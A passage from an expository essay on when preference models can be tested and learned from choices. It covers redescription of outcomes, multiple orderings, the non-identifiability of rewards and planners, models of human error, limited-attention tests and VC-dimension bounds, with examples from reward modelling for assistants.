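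The requirement makes transitivity testable again, but only by adding judgements about what is worth caring about. Broome accepts this; his target is moderate Humeanism, the view that no preference is irrational by itself and that reason condemns only inconsistent combinations. Filipović objects that we have no principled way to decide which differences count. In one variation, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having turned down the real ones. It is unclear whether feeling silly justifies splitting the outcome. Filipović compares him with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. His preferences look irrational, but they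 too rest on bad feelings about a rejected alternative. Filipović would rather give up fine distinctions between outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

Other replies are less demanding. Mamou (2020), in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, argues that the standard theory already presupposes a description that captures everything relevant to the person choosing. This defends the theory but doesn't help an analyst who doesn't know what is relevant. James Dreier proposes distinguishing outcomes only when the person actually has a preference between them, and finding out by asking. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the best of the available principles, but doubt that people could answer such questions in complicated cases.

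Redescribed choices can still be tested if the new description applies to many menus. Suppose that, before seeing any choices, the analyst adopts the rule that the guest never takes the largest slice and otherwise follows an ordering. Sen's two choices fit this rule. From the three slices, the guest could politely take the small or the middle one, and took the middle one. Suppose a fourth slice, smaller than the others, is then added. If the guest now takes the small slice from the original three, even though the middle one is still allowed, the choice contradicts the rule. But if the analyst can decide after each choice what politeness had forbidden, they can say it forbade every slice the guest didn't take, and any choice would fit.

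The same thing happens when outcomes are uncertain. In a famous thought experiment by Maurice Allais, someone chooses between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of 100 million and a 10 percent chance of 500 million. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain money first and the chance of 500 million second. With u for utility, the first choice requires

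0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0),

and the second requires the opposite.

A common redescription treats winning nothing after turning down a certain 100 million as a separate outcome, because it brings regret. If its utility is r, and the utility of winning nothing in the second choice is z, the two conditions become

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 r and 0.11 u(100) < 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 z.

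Both can hold whenever r is less than z. But the opposite choices, the gamble first and the chance of 100 million second, would fit equally well with r greater than z. If the analyst can set r and z freely, all four combinations of choices fit. An analyst who says in advance that regret never makes an outcome better rules out the opposite choices. Baccelli and Mongin add that a regretful person should also mind winning 100 million when the gamble would have paid 500 million. The usual redescription leaves that regret out, and once it is included, the result depends on how strong each regret is.

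### Several orderings

Someone might also have more than one ordering, such as one for work and one for home. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, ask how many orderings an analyst needs if each pick has to be best according to at least one of them. Their data are a complete choice function, which gives the person's pick from every possible menu drawn from n options. n orderings are enough, because the analyst can put a different option at the top of each and explain every pick by the ordering that ranks it first.

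In fact, n − 1 orderings are enough. Let b be any option that the person does not pick from the full menu of n. For each other option a, the model includes an ordering with a first and b second. If the person picks something other than b, that option is first in its own ordering. If the person picks b, the menu must be missing some option x, so b is the best available option in the ordering that has x first and b second.

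Suppose there are three options, the person picks A from the menu of three, and b in the proof is B. The proof then gives the orderings A, B, C and C, B, A. The first explains the pick of A from the full menu. The two orderings disagree on every pair, so one of them explains whichever option the person picks. For the user who went round in a circle, the first ordering explains A over B and B over C, and the second explains C over A. Three options give three pairs and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. Six of them follow a single ordering, and the other 18 need exactly two.

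If the data consist only of pairwise comparisons, two orderings of the options are enough to fit any set of answers, no matter how many options there are. Any ordering and its reverse disagree about every pair, so one of them fits each answer. Most data for reward models are comparisons, so a model could fit any annotator's answers if it allowed each annotator two orderings and let the analyst decide afterwards which one the annotator was using for each answer.

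Kalai and colleagues prove that, as the number of options n grows, the share of choice functions that fewer than n − 1 orderings can explain approaches zero. For 20 options, their formula gives a share of at most about 0.2 percent. A limit of 18 orderings would therefore rule out almost all possible behaviour, but only for an analyst who had seen the person's picks from more than a million menus. With less complete data, even finding the smallest number of orderings that explains the picks is hard. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) show in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that this problem is NP-complete for arbitrary collections of menus, so no efficient general method is known.

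Kalai and colleagues suggest that an explanation is more meaningful the fewer orderings it uses, but they admit that this is a crude measure. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows one simple rule, yet explaining that guest's choices among 1,000 slices would take ten orderings. The number of orderings matters less than whether the analyst can say when each one applies. Kalai and colleagues borrow an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a diner chooses chicken over steak, but chooses steak when frog's legs are also on the menu, perhaps because a restaurant that serves them has a good cook. Two orderings explain this, and the presence of frog's legs determines which one the diner uses. If the analyst fixes that rule in advance, a diner who chooses chicken from chicken and steak, but steak from chicken, steak and fish, contradicts it, because neither menu includes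 frog's legs.

### Random tastes on one menu

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions. An analyst can model this by assuming that each answer comes from a preference ordering drawn at random, with fixed probabilities. If everyone chooses from the same menu, this model fits any results.

Suppose 50 percent of answers favour A, 30 percent B and 20 percent C. The analyst can match these figures by giving probability 0.5 to an ordering with A at the top, 0.3 to one with B at the top and 0.2 to one with C at the top. The same method works for any number of options and any percentages, because the positions below the top make no difference. A million more answers would only make the percentages more precise. The analyst also can't tell from the data whether the answers came from one person whose tastes vary or from many people with fixed but different tastes.

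A second menu can contradict the model if it overlaps with the first and the same probabilities apply to both. Suppose the analyst removes C. Everyone who ranked A or B first still picks that option, and only the 20 percent who ranked C first choose again, so A's share must be between 50 and 70 percent. Apart from sampling error, a share of 40 percent would contradict the model. But if the analyst can assign new probabilities for each menu, the model can fit that result too.

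### What the restrictions assume

An analyst who chooses a restriction after seeing the answers can always find one that the answers satisfy. The analyst therefore has to choose it before seeing them. Many restrictions are also claims about what people value. Letting utility depend only on what people end up owning, for example, assumes that they don't care how they got it. Someone who would sell a mug bought from a shop, but never an identical one given by a friend, doesn't meet that assumption. Similarly, using a reward model that scores replies only on length, citations and tone assumes that nothing else about a reply matters to the user.

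These are mostly claims about what people do care about, whereas Broome's requirement concerns what it is rational to care about. Someone building an assistant can often manage with only the first kind of claim. If Herb really hates holding Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen, a good model of Herb should include that, whether or not the feeling makes sense. But the developer must not invent a new aversion each time Herb makes a surprising choice. Similarly, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that decision theory should keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put the constraints on the utility function. The rule by itself then predicts very little, and most of the empirical content comes from what the analyst assumes people want.

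This makes a failed test harder to interpret. If choices contradict a restricted model, the person may have no stable preferences, or the restriction may have left out something they care about. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that choices alone can't show which is true, because their consistency depends on other facts, such as the guest's wish to be polite. Some restrictions apply to the planner rather than to values. The driver who visits different cafés from home and from work may have misjudged the distances, and an analyst who doesn't restrict the planner can explain any choice that doesn't fit as a mistake.

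An analyst can still learn from a failure by turning the explanation for it into a new restriction and collecting more choices. Suppose the user who completed the cycle picked C over A late at night, and C is the shortest of the three replies. The analyst might guess that this user wants shorter replies when tired. The cycle doesn't test this guess, because the analyst chose the guess to fit it. But if the guess is right, the user should also prefer the shorter of two new replies late the following night, which the analyst can check.

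## Separating values from mistakes

The user who completed the cycle may have misread one of the replies, rather than having a preference for short ones at night. People often choose things they don't want, so an analyst who infers values from choices usually also needs an account of error. But the analyst can then use that account to explain away choices that would otherwise contradict the model of values.

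Suppose the analyst assumes that the user ranks the replies but may make one mistake. Comparing every pair among three replies can then no longer contradict the model, because reversing any one answer in a cycle produces a ranking. The user whose answers formed a cycle could have any of three rankings, depending on which answer was the mistake. With four replies, one mistake is still enough to explain all 64 patterns of answers. With five, the answers can contradict the model, because they can form two cycles that share no comparison, and a single mistake can't explain both. If the analyst puts no limit on mistakes, no answers can contradict the model, however many replies the user compares.

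### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an observer can learn without such a limit. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns wants into actions, biases included. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy π, which gives an action for every situation:

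π = p(R).

They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Sparse data therefore doesn't cause the problem they describe, and observing more choices can't solve it.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any R, there is a planner that returns π no matter what reward function it receives, and this planner reproduces the behaviour. The assistant's user, who picked A over B, C over D and E over F, fits all of these descriptions:

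| Planner | Rewards | What the user wants, if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher reward | 1 for A, C and E; 0 for B, D and F | The replies they picked |
| Always takes the lower reward | −1 for A, C and E; 0 for B, D and F | The replies they rejected |
| Takes A, C and E whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |

An analyst who allows only perfect maximisers and perfect minimisers can still test whether the user's choices follow a ranking, because the reverse of a ranking is also a ranking and neither fits a cycle. But the analyst can no longer tell which end of the ranking the user prefers. Once the analyst also allows the indifferent planner in the last row, the test no longer works, because that planner could just as easily have produced a cycle.

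An AI system that acts on the wrong description could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the true one

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for separating values from mistakes. They measure how simple a planner and reward pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

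If a pair fits the behaviour, running its planner on its reward produces the policy. Adding a short instruction to do this turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A few instructions also turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three strange pairs. For the maximiser, the instructions are to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then choose the action with the highest reward. All three strange pairs are therefore within some constant c of the shortest possible length for any pair that fits.

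The pair that people would consider reasonable contains more information than the behaviour does, because it also implies how far each choice fell short of what the person wanted. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this pair is therefore well above the minimum length, so a preference for short programs would not select it.

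This argument depends heavily on the constant c. Program lengths depend on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the program for the true pair is a single character. The proof excludes such languages by requiring that the conversions between pairs add at most c to the length, for a c that seems "intuitively low enough". But the usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves the probability for every extra bit. If the true pair were the shortest and each strange pair took 20 more bits, the true pair would be about a million times more probable than any one of them, yet with c set at 20, all four would still count as among the simplest.

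The claim that simplicity selects a strange pair therefore depends on the conjecture, not the proof, and the evidence for the conjecture is indirect. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, some people change their minds about Allais's gambles after hearing an argument, and nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring wants from behaviour. These facts suggest that the reasonable pair is complicated, but the conjecture also requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. That program must be very long too, because it has to reproduce everything a human brain would do. If brains compute actions from separate wants and plans, the shortest program might already contain the true pair.

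The reversed pair is a harder problem. Suppose a program describes a planner that seeks the highest reward and a reward function that gives +1 for a good meal. Changing "highest" to "lowest" and +1 to −1 gives the same behaviour and need not lengthen the program. If "highest" were shorter to write in the chosen language, a preference for shorter programs would favour the maximiser, but for a reason unrelated to the person.

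Other measures of simplicity don't help much. If we also count running time, the indifferent planner still does well, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three strange pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in some situations and maximises an invented reward in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions", which are claims we can't get from observation about what people want or how they plan.

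### Bias or taste

Armstrong illustrates the need for such assumptions with three ways of selling chocolates. In the first, buyers think of the last two digits of their social security number before saying what they would pay, and the digits influence their answer. In the second, one seller is polite and another is very rude. In the third, one batch is delicious and the other is disgusting.

Suppose that in all three cases, changing one detail changes a buyer's offer from $12 to $8. Almost everyone would call the first difference a bias and the third a taste, and people would disagree about the second. The offers alone can't justify these judgements. An analyst could fit the same offers with a reward function in which chocolates really are worth more to someone who has just thought of a high number, or with a planner that makes people overreact to flavour.

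The judgement affects what an assistant should do. If the rude seller charges $2 less for the same chocolates, an assistant will send the buyer there if it treats the dislike of rudeness as a bias, but not if it treats the dislike as a taste, because the buyer would give up $4 to avoid the rudeness.

Armstrong proposes taking the missing assumptions from the models people have of themselves and one another, since people largely agree about which acts are irrational. This can make the combined model testable. For example, an analyst might decide in advance that a number a buyer has just thought of has no effect on how much the buyer values chocolate, and can only move the buyer's offers closer to that number. A buyer whose offers fell as the number rose would then contradict the model. The analyst has to assume that the shared judgement is correct, and gets little help where people disagree,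 as they do about the rude seller.

### Assuming a form of error

Researchers usually assume a general form of error instead of judging whether each act is a mistake. The most common is *Boltzmann rationality*, which assumes that people take better actions more often, with random slips. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. If we assume only random slips, we can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. We assume the first because we know people tend to underestimate how long tasks take.

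How much an analyst can infer depends on how specific their assumptions about people's errors are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to act well. If the analyst assumes only that these people's average losses from not knowing the best policy shrink towards zero over time, the analyst can generally infer only the preferred action in each situation. Assuming Boltzmann rationality gives guarantees about the whole reward function, because the frequency of each inferior action then indicates how much worse it is. But this is a strange assumption to make about learners, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action.

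A known bias can even make choices more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational traveller keeps away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so only the optimist's route reveals which reward the traveller prefers. But the analyst has to know that the traveller is an optimist, because a rational traveller might take the same route if the reward were enormous.

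The problem also affects the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model with

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in reward the person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay to it, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first reply. If η can differ from pair to pair, any rewards fit any choice frequencies. Suppose people pick A over B 70 percent of the time, which requires the sum to be about 0.85. An analyst who insists that B is better by 2 can set β to 1 and η to 2.85.

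Setting every default to zero makes the model partly testable again, even if attention can still vary freely between pairs. More attention can strengthen a preference but can't reverse it, so any majority must favour the better reply. A cycle of majorities would therefore contradict the model. But this requires assuming that the layout, order and familiarity of the replies never sway anyone.

The size of a reward difference remains uncertain. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". People might split evenly over two medical answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few readers notice. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model infers a reward difference of zero in both cases.

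### Theories that fit only the menus someone saw

A theory of human error can be precise enough for choices to contradict it and still pass a badly designed test. Economists have proposed many theories of *bounded rationality*, which describe how people with limited attention or patience choose. A person's observed choices are consistent with such a theory only if they can be extended to choices from every possible menu without violating the theory. In *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) show that some earlier studies checked only whether an explanation worked on the observed menus, not whether it could be extended to the others.

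For an ordinary preference ordering, the two tests agree, because the ordering that explains the observed picks also gives a pick from every other menu. They can disagree for theories stated differently. Suppose that, under a theory, people pick an option that nothing else on the menu beats, and "beats" can form cycles. The user who completed the cycle seems to fit, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But when all three are on one menu, each option loses to another, so no pick fits the theory.

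A longer example in the paper uses a theory of limited attention by Masatlioglu and colleagues. In this theory, a person has a preference ordering but considers only some of the options on each menu, and picks the best of those. The only restriction on attention is that removing an option the person wasn't considering doesn't change which options they consider. The example has five new options, A, B, D, E and F, and six observed choices.

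| Menu | Pick |
|---|---|
| A, E | E |
| E, F | F |
| A, B, D | D |
| A, D, E | A |
| B, D, E | B |
| B, E, F | E |

The choices pass the narrower test. Suppose the person ranks the options A, D, E, B, F from best to worst, and on each observed menu considers only the option they picked and any ranked below it. Every pick is then the best option considered. The restriction on attention could fail only where one observed menu contains another, which happens twice: {A, D, E} contains {A, E}, and {B, E, F} contains {E, F}. The smaller menus leave out D and B respectively, and the person was considering both of those options on the larger menus, so the restriction doesn't apply.

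However, nobody who follows the theory could make these six choices:

1. The person picks A from A, D, E but E from A, E. Removing D changed the pick, so the person must have been considering D. They picked A anyway, so they prefer A to D.
2. The person picks E from B, E, F but F from E, F. By the same reasoning, they were considering B and prefer E to B.
3. Now consider the unobserved menu B, D. The person picks D from A, B, D although they prefer A to D, so they can't have been considering A. Removing A then changes nothing, and they must pick D from B, D.
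4. The person picks B from B, D, E although they prefer E to B, so they can't have been considering E. Removing E changes nothing either, and they must pick B from B, D.

Steps 3 and 4 require two different picks from the same menu. The six choices therefore contradict the theory, although it seems to fit every observed menu.

de Clippel and Rozen give a test that finds such contradictions without listing the missing menus. Suppose a person makes different picks from two menus, and both picks are available on both menus. The person must then prefer one of the picks to some option that appears only on the menu it came from. The choices are consistent with limited attention exactly when a relation without cycles meets all these conditions. In the example, the picks from A, B, D and B, D, E require the person to prefer D to A or B to E, and steps 1 and 2 have ruled out both.

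This test also shows how many patterns of choice the theory allows. Its conditions apply only when two different menus share at least two options, which two different pairs can never do. If a questionnaire contains only pairwise comparisons, limited attention therefore fits every pattern of answers, including cycles. Larger menus help only if there are more than three options in total, because every choice function on three options fits limited attention.

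The test can be hard to run because many of its conditions can be met in more than one way, and a computer may have to try a huge number of combinations. de Clippel and Rozen prove that testing this theory is NP-hard in general. The test becomes easy if, whenever two menus conflict, the analyst has also observed the person's choice from the options the menus share. In the example, this means asking about three more pairs: A and D, B and D, and B and E. Asking about B and D alone would have exposed this contradiction, even with the narrower test, whichever option the person picked.

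### Evidence besides choices

If a user says "I meant to pick the other one", the analyst can treat the choice as an error and keep the inferred ordering. This adds testable content if the analyst commits to trusting such statements, because a cycle of choices that the user stands by would then contradict the model. But speech is also behaviour, and a planner that makes someone say they enjoy opera whatever their tastes is as easy to write as one that makes them buy the tickets. The analyst must therefore assume that people are sincere and know what they want, and even changing the order of questions can alter what people say about their values.

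Response times are evidence that people don't deliberately provide. Psychologists often use drift-diffusion models, in which someone gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. A larger difference in value makes the evidence build up faster, so stronger preferences should produce quicker choices. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this relationship to train reward models. A model that predicts both choices and response times can fail where one that predicts only choices would fit, for example if people choose slowly when the fitted reward difference is large.

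The analyst then has to assume that faster choices reflect stronger preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a sign of preference strength, but acknowledges that the relationship is complicated. A long reply takes longer to read, and someone may choose quickly because one reply looks better at a glance. In the medical example, a quick choice could mean that the reader missed the error.

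Looking at how someone reaches a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. Both explanations fit the call, though their reward functions are exact opposites.

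If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would separate the two explanations, but only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. For a human, we would have to find out what different patterns of brain activity represent. A more practical test would be to remove Alice's uncertainty about the cards by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, although we would still be assuming that she tries to get what she wants.

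### Learning the mistakes where the goal is known

If an analyst already knows what someone wants in one task, that person's behaviour in the task can reveal how they plan. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that the server wants only to win the game. This let them infer what servers believe about how serve direction affects their chances. They also had to restrict the form of those beliefs, because otherwise they could have explained any serve by saying the player believed it was the best one.

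Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a planner in this way and use it to infer unknown rewards. They simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares gave rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also acted with random noise. The network learned a planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The researchers scored each inference by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards.

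| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start with a perfect planner, then adjust planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Assume people take better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Assume people plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When the simulated people planned perfectly, an exact planning method earned 98 percent of the possible reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards earned about 87 percent.

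The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since nothing in that method favours the true pair over the others. Yet this method, which had learned almost nothing about what people wanted, was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72 percent of the perfect planners' actions, compared with 62 percent for the method that had learned from known rewards. An analyst who judged the methods by their accuracy on new choices would therefore have picked the wrong one for learning values.

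Known goals add empirical content because they fix the planner before the analyst infers unknown wants. For example, a planner that seeks the lowest reward would wrongly predict behavior in tasks where the person heads for a reward the analyst knows about. The analyst can also hold back some of the tasks with known goals and check whether the learned planner predicts what people do in them. But the analyst has to assume that people plan in the same way when the goal is unknown. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Someone who judges risks well on a tennis court may be bad at estimating how long a paper will take to write.

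## How many choices a model can always fit

Restricting the rewards or planners in a preference model helps to test it only if some possible set of answers would violate the restriction. For many models, learning theory gives a number of questions that guarantees such a set exists, whatever the questions are.

A preference model *shatters* a questionnaire if it can fit every possible pattern of answers. A questionnaire with ten comparisons has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. The model's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the length of the longest questionnaire it shatters, or infinite if there is no longest one.

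Bob, the sceptical editor in Basu and Echenique's story, can use the VC dimension of Alice's theory to decide when to stop worrying about how she chose her questions. Suppose the dimension is five and the theory fits a subject's answers to six questions. Whichever six she picked, at least one pattern of answers would have contradicted the theory. If she asked five or fewer, Bob has to read the questions to find out whether the theory could have failed. If the dimension is infinite, he has to read them however many she asked.

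With an unlimited supply of options, the model that allows all orderings has infinite VC dimension, because Alice can always add another pair of new options. For n fixed options, the dimension is n − 1, the largest number of comparisons that can avoid forming a loop. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) uses loops to prove that it can't be higher. *Semantic Sort* (2013) studies judgements about which of two pairs of words is more closely related, and shows that a model that doesn't require transitivity can fit any answers to all the possible comparisons, even when the options are fixed. Five words make ten pairs and 45 comparisons, so the dimension of this model is 45, compared with nine if the ten pairs must follow an ordering.

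Basu and Echenique give single-peaked preferences as their example of a finite dimension, and say these preferences can't shatter even two comparisons. That is true when the pairs lie side by side, like 100 against 200 words and 300 against 400, but not when one pair lies inside the other. Suppose a user chooses between replies of 100 and 400 words, then between replies of 200 and 300. Picking 100 and 300 fits the ranking 300, 200, 100, 400, which has its peak at 300 words. Picking 400 and 200 fits the ranking 200, 300, 400, 100. Picking the shorter reply both times fits a peak at 100, and picking the longer both times fits a peak at 400. Adding a wider pair, such as 50 against 500, can't cause a contradiction, because those two lengths can go at the bottom of the ranking in either order. We can keep adding wider pairs, so the dimension is infinite.

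The dimension falls to one if the analyst also assumes that only the distance from the ideal length matters. Each choice then shows only whether the ideal is above or below the midpoint of the two lengths. For any two comparisons, some pair of answers is impossible to fit, because it would place the ideal below the lower midpoint and above the higher one.

### Bets on a race

Basu and Echenique's main results concern choices with uncertain outcomes, such as a choice among bets on a ten-horse race. They assume that the person choosing values money in proportion to its amount, so the models differ only in how they treat the chances.

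An expected-utility maximiser gives each horse a probability of winning and picks the bet with the higher average payoff. With eleven choices, there is always some set of answers that would contradict this model, and the number of choices needed grows in proportion to the number of horses.

*Choquet expected utility* gives a weight to every group of horses, and the weights need not add up like probabilities. Suppose that in a ten-horse race, one bet pays £1 if any of five named horses wins and loses £1 otherwise, and a second bet does the same for the other five. An expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer to refuse both, since one group must have at least a 50 percent chance of containing the winner. Under the Choquet model, someone who distrusts their knowledge of the horses can give each group a weight of one third and refuse both.

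There are 252 ways to choose five horses from ten. The Choquet model requires only that adding horses to a group never lowers its weight. Since no group of five contains another, the analyst can set all 252 weights independently, and the model can fit any pattern of accepted and refused bets.

In *max-min expected utility*, a person has a set of probability assignments and judges each bet by the one that makes it look worst. With three or more horses, this model has infinite VC dimension. Basu and Echenique construct arbitrarily long lists of bets in which no bet is a mixture of the others. For each bet the person refuses, the analyst can add a probability assignment under which that bet loses money on average but none of the accepted bets does, so the model can fit any pattern of answers.

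| Model | Ten horses | Twenty horses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 11 choices guarantee a possible contradiction | 21 choices do |
| Choquet expected utility | More than 250 needed | More than 180,000 needed |
| Max-min expected utility | No number is enough | No number is enough |

If the max-min set could have only a limited number of extreme assignments, the model's dimension would be finite. With two horses, the set is a range of probabilities for the first horse, and the dimension is two. But the number of adjustable quantities isn't a reliable guide to the dimension in general. Basu and Echenique point out that some models with a single parameter have infinite dimension. A standard example is a model that gives an option of size x a reward of sin(θx). If a person compares suitably chosen sizes with an option of size zero, then whatever the answers, some frequency θ fits them.

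### Rewards that add up features

Many models of an AI system's users have the same form as expected utility. They describe each reply by d features and add up weighted scores:

r(y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + … + w_d f_d(y).

Only the differences between two replies' features affect which one has the higher reward. Suppose the assistant scores them on brevity, citations and bluntness, and its three pairs of replies differ as follows.

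| Difference | Brevity | Citations | Bluntness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C minus D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E minus F | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With these pairs, the assistant can fit every pattern of answers.

| Picks | Weight on brevity | Weight on citations | Weight on bluntness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, F | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| A, D, E | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| B, C, E | −1 | −1 | 3 |

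Reversing all the signs in a row fits the opposite picks, which covers the remaining four patterns. In the second row, for example, A beats B by −1 + 3 = 2, C beats D by 3 − 1 = 2, and F beats E by 2. The assistant would describe this user as someone who loves citations and dislikes brevity and bluntness, even though it has no evidence that the user weighs features at all.

This works because the three rows of differences are *linearly independent*, meaning no row is a sum of multiples of the others. Three independent equations in three unknown weights have a solution for any reward gaps we choose. Likewise, a model with d features can fit any answers to d comparisons whose differences are linearly independent.

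A fourth comparison makes a contradiction possible. Suppose reply G scores one point higher than H on every feature. The three differences above add up to two points on every feature, so the reward gap between G and H must be half the sum of the other three gaps. If a user picks A, C and E but then picks H over G, no weights fit. With d features, any d + 1 differences are linearly dependent, so there is always some pattern of answers that no weights fit. The VC dimension of this model is therefore exactly d.

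These answers can contradict the linear model even though no reply appears in more than one comparison. But the test is weak because only two of the sixteen patterns fail, so random answers would usually pass.

Restricting the weights can lower the dimension much further. In *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018), Chase and Prasad consider people choosing between schedules of payments over T periods. The dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1 if each period can have any weight, but grows only with the logarithm of T if the weights follow one of the standard discounting formulas.

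Suppose each month's payment counts for q times as much as the previous month's, where q is between 0 and 1. The difference in value between two schedules of T monthly payments is then a polynomial in q, so the predicted choice between them changes at most T − 1 times as q rises from 0 to 1. With k comparisons, these changes divide the range of q into at most k(T − 1) + 1 intervals, and the model predicts one pattern of strict choices within each. Over 120 months, eleven comparisons give at most 1,310 intervals but have 2,048 possible patterns, so the model cannot fit them all. Its dimension is therefore at most ten, compared with about 120 when each month has its own weight.

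### A worst case over questionnaires

If a model has infinite VC dimension, then for any length there is some questionnaire of that length which the model shatters, meaning that it can fit every possible set of answers. Answers to other questionnaires may still contradict the model. For example, the model that allows all orderings has infinite VC dimension because a questionnaire of any length can avoid loops, but choices from three pairs arranged in a loop can refute it.

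The dimension of the linear model is also a worst case. Suppose A is briefer than B, C is briefer than D, and neither pair differs in citations or bluntness. A user who picks A and D contradicts the model with two choices, even though its dimension is three. An analyst who wants to know whether particular choices could have contradicted a model should examine the menus, and rely on VC dimension only when someone else chose the menus or they are unknown.

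*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) calls a hypothesis *always falsifiable* if, after any finite set of observations, further observations could still contradict it. The model of all orderings meets this condition because an analyst can always add questions until they form a loop. A finite VC dimension is a stronger requirement, because every questionnaire beyond a certain length must then allow answers that would contradict the model.

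### From fitting choices to predicting them

VC dimension also helps determine how many choices an analyst needs to predict new ones. The standard framework is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The analyst draws comparisons independently from a fixed, possibly unknown distribution and picks a member of the model that fits the person's answers. The analyst wants to mispredict at most a share ε of new comparisons from the same distribution, and accepts a probability δ of missing this target because of an unlucky sample.

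Suppose an assistant considers 1,000 combinations of weights, one of which is the user's. A combination that mispredicts more than 10 percent of comparisons has less than a 0.9ⁿ chance of fitting the user's answers to n randomly chosen comparisons. The chance that at least one such combination fits them all is therefore below 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ, which is less than 5 percent once n reaches 94. Doubling the list to 2,000 combinations raises the number of answers needed only to 101.

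A linear model has infinitely many combinations of weights, but many of them predict the same answers to any given questionnaire. By Sauer's lemma, a model with finite VC dimension d can fit at most (en/d)ᵈ patterns of answers to n comparisons once n is at least d, where e is about 2.718. Doubling the length of the questionnaire multiplies this limit by 2ᵈ, whereas each extra comparison doubles the number of possible patterns, so the model soon fits only a tiny share of them. An argument like the one for 1,000 combinations then applies.

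The number of comparisons that the best learning method needs is of the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Twice as many features require up to about twice as many comparisons, and halving the permitted error doubles the number. A method that picks any preference in the model that fits the choices may need somewhat more. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of comparisons is enough for every distribution and every preference in the model. Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that a model is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Basu and Echenique conclude that an analyst can learn expected-utility preferences from fairly few choices, but Choquet preferences only from very many. With three or more states, no number of choices guarantees accurate predictions under the max-min model.

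*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) studies an estimator that picks the preference that disagrees with the fewest of a person's noisy choices. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimate approaches the true preference as data accumulate, even if the VC dimension is infinite. If the dimension is finite, the analyst can also say in advance how large a sample would be enough, without knowing which preference is true.

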